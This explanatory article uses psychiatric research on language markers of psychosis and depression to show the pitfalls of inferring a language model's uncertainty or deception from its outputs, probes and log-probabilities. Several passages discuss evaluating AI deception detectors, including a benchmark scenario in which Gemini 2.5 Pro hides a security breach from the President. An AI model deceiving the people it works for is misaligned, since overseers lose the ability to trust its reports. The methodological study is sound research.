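# Can a language model's outputs reveal its internal state? Lessons from psychiatric research on language markers

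## What it means to read a hidden state from words

A language marker is a measurable feature of speech or text that researchers take as a sign of a state they cannot observe directly. Psychiatry has searched for such markers for about two decades, mostly for psychosis (a loss of contact with reality that can bring hallucinations and delusions) and for depression. Neither condition has a routine laboratory test, so clinicians rely on an interview, a history and, above all, what the patient says. A person questioning a large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has even less to go on, because they have only the words of the reply. The model may have chosen its answer almost at random, or it may have produced a falsehood to mislead, and the user may see no sign of either.

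The condition that an observer wants to infer is the hidden state: a disorder or mood in a person; uncertainty, belief or intent to deceive in a model. (Machine-learning papers often use "hidden state" for the numbers inside a network. Their other name, activations, avoids the confusion.)

Psychiatrists already treat the meaning, grammar and sound of speech as signs of a person's mental state, according to a workshop of clinicians, linguists and computer scientists reported in *Natural Language Processing Markers for Psychosis and Other Psychiatric Disorders* (Corona Hernández, Corcoran and colleagues, 2023). Among young people at high risk of psychosis, for instance, longer and more frequent pauses went with more severe "negative" symptoms, such as withdrawal and flattened emotion. Other markers are based on meaning, such as how closely each sentence follows from the one before.

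The comparison between patients and models concerns only method. Psychiatrists have tried many ways of inferring a person's state from their words, and their failures are at least as useful here as their successes. The comparison doesn't require a model to have a mental illness, a mood or any feeling. Even "uncertainty" can be purely statistical. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a property of the probabilities a model assigns to possible responses, while noting that the field has no agreed definition.

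### What an observer can get from a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An observer can collect evidence at several points in this process.

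| Evidence | What the observer collects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The wording of a single reply, including hedges such as "probably" | Output-only |
| Repeated answers | Many replies to the same question, and how far they disagree | Output-only |
| Displayed reasoning | The working that a model writes before its answer, where the provider shows it | Output-only |
| Self-report | A reply to a question about the model itself, such as "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" | Output-only |
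| Log-probabilities | The probabilities of possible next tokens, on a logarithmic scale | In between |
| Activations | The numbers inside the network while it processes text | Internal readout |

An output-only signal is one that an observer can compute from the text a model produces alone. An internal readout is a measurement taken inside the model. The most common is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to predict a property such as whether a statement is true.

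The reasoning shown to a user may be only a summary of the model's full reasoning. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI reasoning models on its cloud service describes the reasoning tokens as hidden, meaning that the service counts them but does not return them. Customers can request a summary, but the service does not guarantee one for every request. A summary is still text, so it counts as output.

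Self-report is similarly hard to classify. A researcher can ask a model whether its last answer was correct and read the reply, which is an output-only signal. The researcher can also ignore the reply and look up the probability the model gave to "true". Agnimo and colleagues classify this second method as one that needs access to the model's internals, though the question is the same.

People who classify access to AI systems disagree about where log-probabilities belong. Agnimo and colleagues group them with internal states. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts both sampling probabilities and activations in a middle category, "grey-box". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats log-probability access as its own category, separate from black-box access, which lets an auditor see only outputs.

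Log-probabilities can reasonably be placed between a model's words and its hidden state, because they describe what the model might have written and an observer can approximate them from text alone. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes how to do this. The observer gives the model the same opening many times and counts how often each token comes next. A token with a probability of 0.3 should appear in about 30 of 100 attempts. In a test of this method, the ranking of the estimated probabilities correlated highly with the ranking of the real ones.

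Ordinary users often cannot get a model's actual token probabilities. Some commercial services return probabilities for only a few top tokens and others return none, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning, and two of the models the guide covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, cannot run with reasoning off. A good result from log-probabilities on an open model is therefore weak evidence of what someone could learn from GPT-6 Astra's text.

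Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, provide markers of its state just as its outputs do, so their results also call for caution. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers favoured by two models that are now very old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with the predictions of probes. The probes were more accurate, in one case by a wide margin. On a set of true and false factual claims, GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's 71.0%. Earlier researchers had taken such gaps as a sign that models "lie". Liu and colleagues found that most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was unsure, and that confident contradictions were mostly rare. They also point out that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

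### Averages, individual cases and the state itself

Researchers can mean very different things when they report that a marker "works". The weakest claim is that its average differs between groups. A stronger claim is that it identifies individual cases, and the strongest of the three is that it measures the hidden state. Papers and headlines often switch between these claims without distinguishing them.

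Cohen's *d*, the usual measure of a difference in averages, is the gap between two group means divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread within a group. In *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery*, Loth, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) simulated what different values of *d* imply for individuals, with autism research as their test case. At *d* = 0.5, conventionally a medium effect, about 63% of cases fall within one standard deviation of the control group's mean, compared with 68% of controls. Even at *d* = 1, a large effect, 48% of cases fall within that range. A difference can therefore be real and replicable but nearly useless for telling which group a person belongs to. In over 95% of the studies they examined, the abstract reported the findings without the words "on average".

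Picking out individuals reverses the question. As *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry* puts it for brain scans, a group comparison estimates the probability of the marker given the group, whereas a prediction about one person needs the probability of the group given the marker. Long pauses could be common in psychosis while most people who pause a lot are just tired. (The answer also depends on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among those tested.)

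A test's sensitivity is the share of cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it doesn't flag. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the cut-off lies halfway between the means, sensitivity and specificity both equal Φ(*d*/2), where *d* is the gap between the means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A medium effect of 0.5 gives about 60% for each, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Reaching about 80% for each, which researchers often accept as the minimum for a diagnostic test, takes a *d* of 1.66. Psychiatric markers seldom get near that. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups*, a review of blood and other biological markers in schizophrenia and depression, reports that differences are often small to medium and reproduce poorly, and that the groups overlap heavily.

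Loth and colleagues also point out that the bell curves are an assumption, and that a small difference in means can conceal a subgroup in which the marker is far outside the normal range. A marker that worked for only 5% or 10% of patients could still be useful if it predicted their response to treatment. But researchers would have to show that the subgroup exists, which is hard to do with small samples. With 20 people per group and a true *d* of 0.2, the share of cases found within one standard deviation of the control mean can range from 40% to 85%.

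Saying that a marker measures the state itself is a claim about causes. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden define a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results, so correlation is not enough. Suppose a research team records all its patients in a hospital and all its controls in a quiet office. A classifier could separate the two groups perfectly by detecting the hospital's ventilation noise, without measuring anything about psychosis. Similarly, a lie detector for models could appear to work by reacting to the phrase "secret agent" in the prompts that researchers use to elicit lies.

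### The scores that studies report

Discrimination is how well a score separates cases from non-cases, or right answers from wrong ones. The most common measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. If two patients score 8 and 5 and two healthy volunteers score 6 and 2, the patient scores higher in three of the four patient–volunteer pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Under the bell-curve assumption, the AUROC equals Φ(*d*/√2), so the medium effect of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.64 and the diagnostic minimum of 1.66 to about 0.88.

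An AUROC involves no cut-off, but anyone who has to act on a score needs one. Imagine 100 transcripts, of which 10 contain a lie. A detector flags 12 and is right about 6 of them. Its precision (the share of alarms that are right) is 0.5, and its recall (the share of lies it finds, also called sensitivity) is 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.55. The detector labels 90 of the 100 transcripts correctly, but so would a detector that never raised an alarm. Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two detectors by averaging recall with the correct-rejection rate (the share of honest transcripts left unflagged). It is 0.77 for the first detector and 0.5 for the one that never raises an alarm.

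Calibration, a separate property, is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the actual share of its answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. A model that gets half its answers right and always states 50% confidence has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because it states the same confidence for right and wrong answers. Another model might state 99% confidence for every correct answer and 95% for every wrong one. It would discriminate perfectly, but a user who took the 95% at face value would be badly misled.

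All these scores can look excellent because of a confound, which is something other than the hidden state that differs between the groups and produces the signal. The ventilation noise was one, but medication is a more realistic example. Patients usually take drugs that healthy volunteers do not, and Corona Hernández and colleagues list drugs, context and social background among the things that shape how people speak. For models, the plainest example is length. A long answer has more room for mistakes, so any score that rises with length may be mistaken for a measure of uncertainty. Agnimo and colleagues therefore compared the 46 uncertainty measures they tested with a simple count of tokens.

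Even a marker free of confounds may mean different things in different groups. A marker has measurement invariance if it bears the same relation to the hidden state in every group or setting. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale*, tested the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item depression form, for this property in 5,347 Korean adults. Most of the form worked the same way across groups, but men and women with the same underlying level of depression tended to answer the sleep item differently. Hedging could vary in the same way across language models. If "probably" accompanies correct answers 90% of the time in one model and 60% in another, someone who uses both can't take the word to mean the same thing in each.

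### Checking the standard of comparison

Every score above measures how well a marker matches what researchers treat as the truth. In psychiatry that is usually a diagnosis or a questionnaire, and neither is very reliable.

In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to read written case descriptions and choose a diagnosis from a list of 30. Two doctors reading the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. For bipolar disorder, 94% of diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis set by senior psychiatrists. For the three schizophrenia cases, only 37% to 54% matched, and the doctors often chose obsessive–compulsive disorder, personality disorder or bipolar disorder instead.

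Agreement can be much higher when clinicians meet a patient than when they read a case. *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* compares agreement in two sets of field trials for schizophrenia, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 in trials of the American manual DSM-5 and 0.87 in trials of the international ICD-11. Much of the gap is probably due to method, since the DSM-5 trials used no structured interview and had two clinicians see the patient at different times. The quality of a diagnostic label therefore depends on how the study arrived at it.

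Questionnaires have the same problem in a milder form. At the usual cut-off of 10 points, the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity and a specificity of 88% for major depression in its original development, so it misclassified roughly one person in eight. A marker that tracked the real condition perfectly would appear to be wrong about all of those people. A classifier trained on faulty labels can also learn the errors and be scored as correct for repeating them.

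With models, researchers can at least check whether an answer is right, but that doesn't show whether the model was uncertain. A model can guess correctly while uncertain or repeat a popular myth with confidence. Agnimo and colleagues state that they compare each uncertainty score with the quality of the response and have no independent estimate of the uncertainty itself.

Deception is harder to label because we have to judge what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone else a false belief to bring about some outcome. They count a system as having a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour, a practical test that doesn't involve feelings.

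Even this modest test is hard to apply. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well, which the benchmark's rules would count as dishonest. But the model also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as in fiction. Models given MASK prompts almost always dropped the role when told to stop role-playing. By contrast, when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to talk it out of claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case the false statement was not a lie.

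Sometimes a model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive, and researchers can then label its output deceptive with fair confidence. But if they counted only these cases as deception, they would label every unspoken deception honest. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers do not yet have the confidently labelled examples needed to test a deception detector properly. Until they do, an AUROC of 0.95 measures how well the detector matches somebody's judgement of what the model believed.

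## The first psychiatric studies and how their language measures work

The best-known language marker in psychosis research is semantic coherence, a score for how closely each stretch of speech relates in meaning to the one before. Disjointed speech is a long-recognized sign of schizophrenia, and clinicians had always judged it by listening. In 2007, Brita Elvevåg, Peter Foltz and colleagues published a way to calculate coherence, and researchers have been adapting their method ever since.

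### Calculating coherence

The method relies on latent semantic analysis (LSA), which turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers, based on the words it appears with in a large collection of texts. Words that appear in similar passages get vectors that point in similar directions. A real LSA vector has 300 to 400 numbers, but this example uses two. The first is high for words about animals, and the second is high for words about money. Suppose someone says, "The dog chased the cat. The vet sent a bill. The bank raised its fees."

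The first step is to average the word vectors in each sentence. If "dog" is (5, 0), "chased" is (3, 2) and "cat" is (4, 1), then the average for the first sentence, leaving out "the", is (4, 1). Suppose the averages for the other two sentences are (3, 2) and (1, 4).

The second step compares two sentences by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors' matching numbers and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. For the first two sentences, this gives (4 × 3 + 1 × 2) / (√17 × √13) ≈ 0.94. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

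| Sentences | Cosine | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and vet | 0.94 | First-order coherence |
| Vet and bank | 0.74 | First-order coherence |
| Dog and bank | 0.47 | Second-order coherence |

First-order coherence is the average cosine between neighbouring sentences, which is 0.84 in this example. Second-order coherence is the average cosine between sentences separated by one other sentence. The example has only one such pair, with a cosine of 0.47. The speaker moves from pets to bank fees in two fairly small steps, so the second-order score shows the drift more clearly.

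A researcher can also take the minimum, which is 0.74 for the neighbours in this example. The choice matters a lot in a long interview. If 200 neighbouring pairs score 0.8 and one scores 0.1, the average is still about 0.80 but the minimum is 0.1.

These scores measure how much sets of words overlap in meaning, which isn't quite what people mean by coherence. In *Automatic Detection of Incoherent Speech for Diagnosing Schizophrenia*, Iter, Yoon and Jurafsky found that the average first-order score did not distinguish nine patients from five healthy people in interviews. One of the lowest-scoring pairs in their data was "Um, badum badum" followed by "A vacation", at 0.18. A rambling passage that repeated the same words about stolen belongings scored 0.98, although repetition can be a symptom.

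Iter and colleagues also found that longer sentences get higher scores. Sentences averaged 24 words in the highest-scoring quarter of sentence pairs and fewer than 11 in the lowest. Sentence length alone can produce this effect. Suppose every word vector consists of a part common to all words plus a random part with ten times the squared length. Two sentences of *n* random words then have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 10/*n*), which is 0.33 for 5 words and 0.67 for 20. Someone who speaks in longer sentences would therefore look more coherent even if they chose their words at random. The minimum score also tends to be lower in longer interviews, because they give more chances for one very low score.

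When Iter and colleagues removed the filler words and used newer word vectors, the scores did separate their two groups, though the sample of 14 people was too small to settle much. Doubts remain, and *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (2026) rejects the practice of treating average similarity between consecutive words as a measure of coherence.

### Patients and healthy volunteers

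Elvevåg and colleagues compared 26 patients with schizophrenia with 25 healthy people of similar age. The participants did word-association and word-listing tasks, told stories and answered interview questions. For longer answers, the researchers moved a window along the words and used cosines to measure how similar each window was to the question, rather than to the previous sentence. They then fitted a line to the cosines. A steeper downward slope meant the speaker had wandered further from the question.

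The scores agreed with clinicians' ratings of disordered thought and assigned speakers to the right group with 80 to 82% accuracy. This was a substantial result, since calling everyone a patient would have been right 51% of the time. But the patients had already been diagnosed, so a study like this can't show whether unusual speech comes before the illness, or how much of the difference comes from treatment and years of being ill.

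Foltz and Elvevåg later criticised researchers for concentrating on accuracy. In *Reflections on the nature of measurement in language-based automated assessments* (Foltz, Chandler and colleagues, 2022), they stand by the original methods but write that most studies only check how well a model agrees with a diagnosis. They would prefer researchers to identify which mental function each measure captures, and then test whether it still does so with other tasks and patients.

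### Predicting psychosis

A marker would be much more useful if it could identify people before they became ill. Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015) were the first to try this with automated coherence scores, in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*. They held interviews of about an hour with 34 people aged 14 to 27 who had mild psychotic symptoms, then followed them for up to two and a half years. Five developed psychosis, between 3 and 16 months after the interview.

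Bedi and colleagues described each participant with three numbers: the minimum first-order coherence, the length of the longest phrase, and how often the person used words such as "which" and "that". These numbers define a point in three-dimensional space for each participant. The classifier finds the smallest convex shape, called a convex hull, that contains everyone who stayed free of psychosis, and predicts psychosis for anyone outside it. All five participants who later developed psychosis were outside the hull, and the researchers reported 100% accuracy.

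Predicting that none of the 34 people would become psychotic would have been 85% accurate, because 29 did not. The best classifier using clinical ratings was less accurate, at 79% (27 of 34), but it found two of the five future patients, so its balanced accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for predicting "nobody". Even if we take the perfect result at face value, five cases are so few that the 95% confidence interval for the share of future patients that the method would find runs from 48% to 100%.

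The 100% accuracy also has a geometric problem. Bedi and colleagues describe a leave-one-out test in which they removed one person, wrapped the surface around the remaining people who stayed free of psychosis, and checked whether the removed person was inside. But some of the 29 people who stayed free of psychosis must be corners of the surface. Removing a corner shrinks the surface, so that person ends up outside it and is wrongly classified as a future patient. A solid shape in three dimensions has at least four corners, so the procedure as described must misclassify at least four of the 29, which limits its accuracy to 88%. The reported 100% matches an easier criterion, that none of the five future patients fell inside the surface around all 29.

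Bedi made a related point in an interview for Psychiatric News' *More Than Words*: "discrimination is not the same as prediction". Another remark from the team in the same article was that the 100 percent record "will not persist". (In 2018 Corcoran and colleagues, from the same group, reported 83% with a different set of features.)

It is also unclear how much coherence contributed to the result. To check that the score measured order in a text, Bedi and colleagues shuffled sentences in chapters from six classic books, including *Moby Dick*, and coherence fell as they moved more sentences. This is good evidence that the score detects shuffled sentences in books, but it doesn't show how much coherence mattered for the participants. To compare speech with symptoms, they looked for the combination of the three speech features that best matched participants' symptom ratings. The correlation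 was not significant for the full set of ratings, but it was 0.57 for total psychotic and negative symptoms. In that combination, phrase length had a weight of −0.68 and coherence only −0.02, so the link with symptoms came almost entirely from how people built their phrases.

In *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density*, Rezaii, Walker and Wolff (2019) trained a classifier on 30 people at high risk of psychosis, 7 of whom became psychotic, and tested the finished classifier on 10 more, 5 of whom did. Bedi's team had too few participants to run such a test on separate people.

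Rezaii and colleagues' first measure, semantic density, is meant to capture speech that uses many words to say little. The program adds up the vectors of a sentence's content words, then looks for the smallest set of meaning components that can rebuild the total. Density is the number of components divided by the number of content words, so a four-word sentence that needs only two components scores 0.5. The second measure is how close a person's sentences are in meaning to a group of words about voices and sounds. They found this group by comparing the speech of future patients with posts by 30,000 Reddit users.

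Density alone classified 8 of the 10 test participants correctly, the voices measure 7, and the two together 9. The 90% accuracy that other papers quote is based on these 10 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The researchers also reported that each measure alone would have scored 100% if they had fitted the model to the same 10 people. For the voices measure, the gap between 70% and 100% comes entirely from choosing the cut-off on the people being tested.

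The diagnostic interview might explain the voices result, since it includes questions about hearing things. Rezaii and colleagues checked for this and found that the interviewers' words did not predict who became ill, and that future patients had not reported more perceptual disturbances than the others. With so few people, these checks could have missed a moderate effect.

These small studies still shape how researchers describe the field. Zhang, Carrió and colleagues (2026) list prediction accuracies of 79% to 100% among the main findings of their review, *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, and caution about sample sizes in the abstract. The range comes from three studies: Bedi's, Rezaii's and Corcoran's.

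### Pronouns and depression

The classic marker of depression is much simpler to calculate. It is the share of a person's words that are first-person singular pronouns ("I", "me", "my"). "I feel like I ruined my day" has three in seven words, or 43%. Researchers measure negative emotion words such as "sad" in the same way, using a dictionary that sorts words into categories. Depressed people may use more first-person pronouns because their attention turns towards themselves and their problems.

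Research on depression and first-person singular pronouns has included far more people, and the effect is small. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Edwards and Holtzman found a correlation of about 0.13, which when squared means the two share under 2% of their variation. If we treat this as a comparison between two groups of equal size, it corresponds to a *d* of about 0.26 and an AUROC of about 0.57, slightly better than guessing.

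Tackman and colleagues ran a larger test in 2019, with 4,754 participants from six laboratories, and got a correlation of 0.10. They also found that most of the effect reflected a general tendency towards negative emotion, which includes anxiety and anger as well as depression. Pronoun use is therefore a good example of a marker that is real at the level of averages, nearly useless for individuals, and probably a sign of a broader state than the one in its name. (Later work found that it also depends on race.)

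### Why small studies report high accuracy

The studies with the fewest participants report the best results, partly because researchers can try so many features. A transcript yields hundreds, such as several versions of coherence, the frequency of every part of speech, sentence lengths and pauses. For example, Bedi and colleagues calculated the minimum, mean, median and spread of their coherence scores and used the one that classified best.

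If a study tests 100 features on 20 people, 10 of them patients, and every feature is no better than a coin toss, each feature has about a 2% chance of classifying at least 15 people correctly. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 88%. The researcher could then publish a marker that has 75% accuracy but is unrelated to the illness. With 200 people, the chance that any such feature reaches 75% is practically zero, even if the researcher tries hundreds of them.

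Combining features makes the problem worse. If a researcher sorts people into low, medium and high on each of 10 features, there are 59,049 possible combinations. A study of 34 people can include at most 34 of them, so the classifier has to extrapolate to the rest. Leave-one-out testing helps only if the researcher repeats every choice, including which features to use, without the data from the person left out. Otherwise, that person's data has already influenced the choice of features used to classify them.

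Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021), in *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*, see this as one reason why medical AI often performs unpredictably in real use. In published attempts to detect Alzheimer's disease and other cognitive impairment from speech, they found that reported accuracy fell as samples grew. If the small studies were unbiased estimates of the same accuracy, their results would vary more than those of large studies but wouldn't be higher on average. Selective publication probably contributes to the difference, since a small study with a mediocre result is hard to publish.

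Research on sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, followed the same pattern. Several teams had reported that they could detect it from recordings of speech. *Reviewing the connection between speech and obstructive sleep apnea* (2016) describes how researchers applied up-to-date methods to the largest database at the time and got results that contradicted the earlier successes. It attributes the discrepancy to small datasets, confounds and the selection of features from a long list.

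### Depression detection today

By 2025 there were enough studies of depression to pool. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 123 publications on using machine learning to detect depression from what people said or wrote. The review excluded studies based only on social media, where researchers often decide who is depressed by reading the same posts they give the classifier.

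Pooled accuracy was 80%. Balanced accuracy, a better measure when most participants are not depressed, was 71%, but it could be calculated for only 16 studies. Under the bell-curve assumption, 71% corresponds to a *d* of about 1.1, which is far better than pronouns alone could give but well below the roughly 1.7 needed for 80% sensitivity and specificity. Accuracy also varied with the source of the text, from 84% for structured clinical interviews to 70% for conversations with therapists, although only two studies used therapist conversations.

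Even these figures are probably optimistic. When a study tried several models, Fisher and colleagues recorded the best one. They required every study to test its model on people outside the training data, but they accepted cross-validation, in which the training and test participants come from the same dataset. Cross-validation is weaker than external validation, in which researchers test a finished model at another site or in another language.

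The datasets are also much less varied than you would expect from the number of papers, because 73 of the 129 results in the review came from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC) or datasets derived from it. DAIC's most popular version has 189 interviews conducted by an animated character on a screen, and a later version has 275. The label in both is a score on the PHQ-8, an eight-item version of the depression questionnaire described earlier. Fisher and colleagues used only one result per dataset in their pooled estimates, so DAIC does not dominate the 80% figure.

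Results on those conversations differ widely. In a table of ten studies, *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.74 for Milintsevich and colleagues, who used text from the 189-interview version, and 0.99 for Mao and colleagues, who used text and sound. Neither team tested its model on any other data.

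## Psychiatric markers tested at new sites, in new languages and on new datasets

Few researchers have tested a language-based predictor of psychosis on a second group of people, and the best-known attempt went fairly well. In *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis*, Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on young people at high risk of psychosis in Los Angeles, then applied it to a group in New York, where it classified 79% of people correctly.

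The Los Angeles cohort had 59 people, 19 of whom became psychotic within two years. The New York cohort, which Bedi's team had studied, had 34 people, 5 of whom became psychotic. In New York, the classifier flagged 3 of the 5 and cleared 24 of the other 29. Predicting that nobody would become psychotic would have been right more often, but the classifier's balanced accuracy was better, at 0.71. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 in Los Angeles to 0.72 in New York. With only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who become psychotic that it would flag runs from 15% to 95%.

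This was also easier than a true external validation. Eleven of the 14 features Corcoran and colleagues used had differed between the outcome groups in Los Angeles. The other three, based on words such as "which" and "who", came from Bedi's study of the same New Yorkers, so the New York results had already influenced the choice of features. The team also shifted, rotated and rescaled the New York data to line them up with the Los Angeles data. This was legitimate because they didn't use any information about who became ill, but it requires data from a whole group, so a clinic couldn't do it with only one new patient.

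The marker had also changed. In Los Angeles, participants retold a story and made up another, but their replies averaged fewer than 20 words, too short for comparing sentences. The researchers instead measured the similarity between words five to eight words apart. Their classifier combined these scores with the frequency of possessive pronouns such as "her" and "my". They did not test Bedi's original three features in Los Angeles. When they applied Bedi's convex hull method to the new features, it identified 11 of the 19 future patients in Los Angeles and 3 of the 5 in New York, where the original version had identified all 5.

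A later study in Singapore found no sign that coherence predicts psychosis. In *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures*, Tan, Lieu and colleagues (2025) analysed 45-second recordings of 41 high-risk people pretending to compete for the title of most interesting person in Singapore. Twelve became psychotic, 15 recovered and 14 remained at high risk. Coherence, measured as the average similarity between neighbouring words, did not differ significantly between these groups. But people who became psychotic spoke more slowly than those who recovered, and used more short pauses and interjections.

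A study of 41 people can easily miss a moderate difference, so this is only weak evidence against coherence as a marker. The result for pauses is limited because the recordings of people who became psychotic came from the year before their illness began, while the others came from the start of the study. Tan and colleagues may therefore have found a useful sign that psychosis is close, rather than a way to predict who will eventually develop it.

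### Coherence in Danish, German and Chinese

All the participants in these studies spoke English. To test whether coherence scores work in other languages, a research team collected speech from 187 people with schizophrenia and 200 healthy controls who spoke Danish, German or Chinese. Every participant described short animations of moving triangles. The team then calculated 14 previously published coherence measures.

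Of the 14 measures, only second-order coherence, which skips over immediate neighbours, gave consistent results across the samples and languages. On some of the other measures, German and Chinese patients were less coherent than the controls, as expected, but Danish patients were more coherent. The links between coherence and symptoms were also mostly inconsistent across languages and rating scales.

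The Danish result is worse for the marker than finding no difference, because a classifier trained on German speakers to treat low coherence as a sign of schizophrenia would tend to label the healthy Danes as patients and the patients as healthy. The Danish sample was also the largest of the three, with 111 patients and 129 controls, so the result is hard to dismiss as small-sample noise.

One possible explanation is that many of these scores don't measure coherence. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* tested 131 measures on texts by the general public that people had already rated for coherence from 1 to 3. There were 4,800 texts in English, 1,002 in Danish and 500 in Chinese. Only six measures tracked the ratings in the same direction in all three languages.

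Average similarity between neighbouring words was not among the six. Calculated with fixed word vectors, it did not correlate significantly with the ratings. When the researchers instead used BERT, an older language model that adjusts each word's vector to its context, similarity rose with coherence in English but fell as coherence rose in Chinese. In the paper's example of the problem, "A fox jumped over the tree" has an average word similarity of 0.160, lower than the 0.194 for the scrambled "fox tree jumped over the a".

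Similarity between neighbouring sentences did pass the test, and so did perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's words are according to a language model. But nearly all the correlations with human ratings were below 0.3 in magnitude, and the strongest was −0.36, for perplexity in English. The correlations were weak partly because raters often disagreed about the same text, but that doesn't explain why a measure's correlation would be positive in one of the two languages, English and Chinese, and negative in the other.

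The same researchers also had experts rate the speech of 94 English speakers without knowing their diagnoses. The experts rated people in a first episode of psychosis as clearly less coherent than healthy people. Clinicians therefore seem to be right that people with psychosis speak less coherently, and the problem is with the automated scores.

### How the wrong measure can still separate groups

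Even if average word similarity doesn't measure coherence, a confound could explain why it has distinguished patients from healthy people.

Sentence length is one possible explanation. Suppose everyone in two studies chooses words at random. In the first study, the healthy people speak in 15-word sentences and the patients in 10-word sentences. By the earlier formula, the healthy people score 0.60 and the patients 0.50, so a researcher concludes that the patients are less coherent. In the second study, the patients ramble in 20-word sentences and score 0.67, so they look more coherent than the healthy people.

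Either result could be highly significant and replicate many times, as long as researchers kept recruiting similar patients and giving them the same task. It would disappear or reverse only when they changed the patients or the task. This may be why the literature on schizophrenia contains both findings. Several studies have reported that patients' neighbouring words or sentences are more similar in meaning than those of healthy people, the opposite of what the original theory predicted. Some researchers now describe this as a "shrunk" semantic space.

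We don't know that sentence length caused the Danish reversal, since repetition, vocabulary and the word vectors for each language could all have similar effects. More generally, repeating a study under the same conditions can confirm that a difference exists without confirming what it means.

### Voice recordings

In *Vocal markers of schizophrenia*, Parola, Jessen and colleagues (2024) found that voice-based classifiers performed substantially worse on a language they weren't trained on, even though pitch and pauses don't depend on a language's vocabulary. The study included 217 patients and 221 controls who spoke Danish, German or Chinese. On new speakers of the training language, the classifiers reached an F1 of about 0.75, similar to the best published results.

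Training on several languages didn't solve the problem, as these models had an F1 of about 0.50. Because there were nearly equal numbers of patients and controls, guessing at random would also give about 0.50, and classifying everyone as a patient would give 0.66.

A larger study, *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only* (He, Kirdun and colleagues, October 2026), combined recordings of 453 patients from ten countries. Its models used the sound of speech to predict how severely clinicians had rated eight symptoms on a scale from 1 to 7, rather than to diagnose schizophrenia. The researchers reached the more hopeful conclusion that speech carries a rich signal of severity that generalises across languages.

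The evidence from He and colleagues is weaker than this suggests. For patients left out of training, the best models explained 7% to 38% of the variation in ratings, depending on the symptom. Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each final model by comparing the candidates' results on those same patients. Every language in the test was also in the training data, so the main result doesn't show how well the models would work in a new language.

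The models may also have benefited from differences between the patient groups. The average rating for delusions was 1.7 in the Czech group and 4.3 in the French group. From the reported averages and spreads, we can calculate that guessing the group average for each patient would account for about 20% of the variation in delusion ratings across all 453 patients. The speech model accounted for 18% among the test patients. The comparison is rough because it uses different sets of people, but it shows that a model could get a similar result just by recognising the language.

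He and colleagues tested their models on five people from a separate study, three of whom spoke Catalan, which was not in the training data. They write that the models performed "relatively, and surprisingly, well". For delusions, the typical error was 1.64 points, but guessing a 3 for everyone would have given an error of 1.70. At the first visit, the model gave its highest delusion score to the only person clinicians had given the lowest possible rating. For hallucinations, it predicted scores between 0.9 and 1.5 for people clinicians had rated 3 to 5. Five people are too few to prove that the models fail, but these results don't suggest that they work on new patients.

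### Depression classifiers on other datasets

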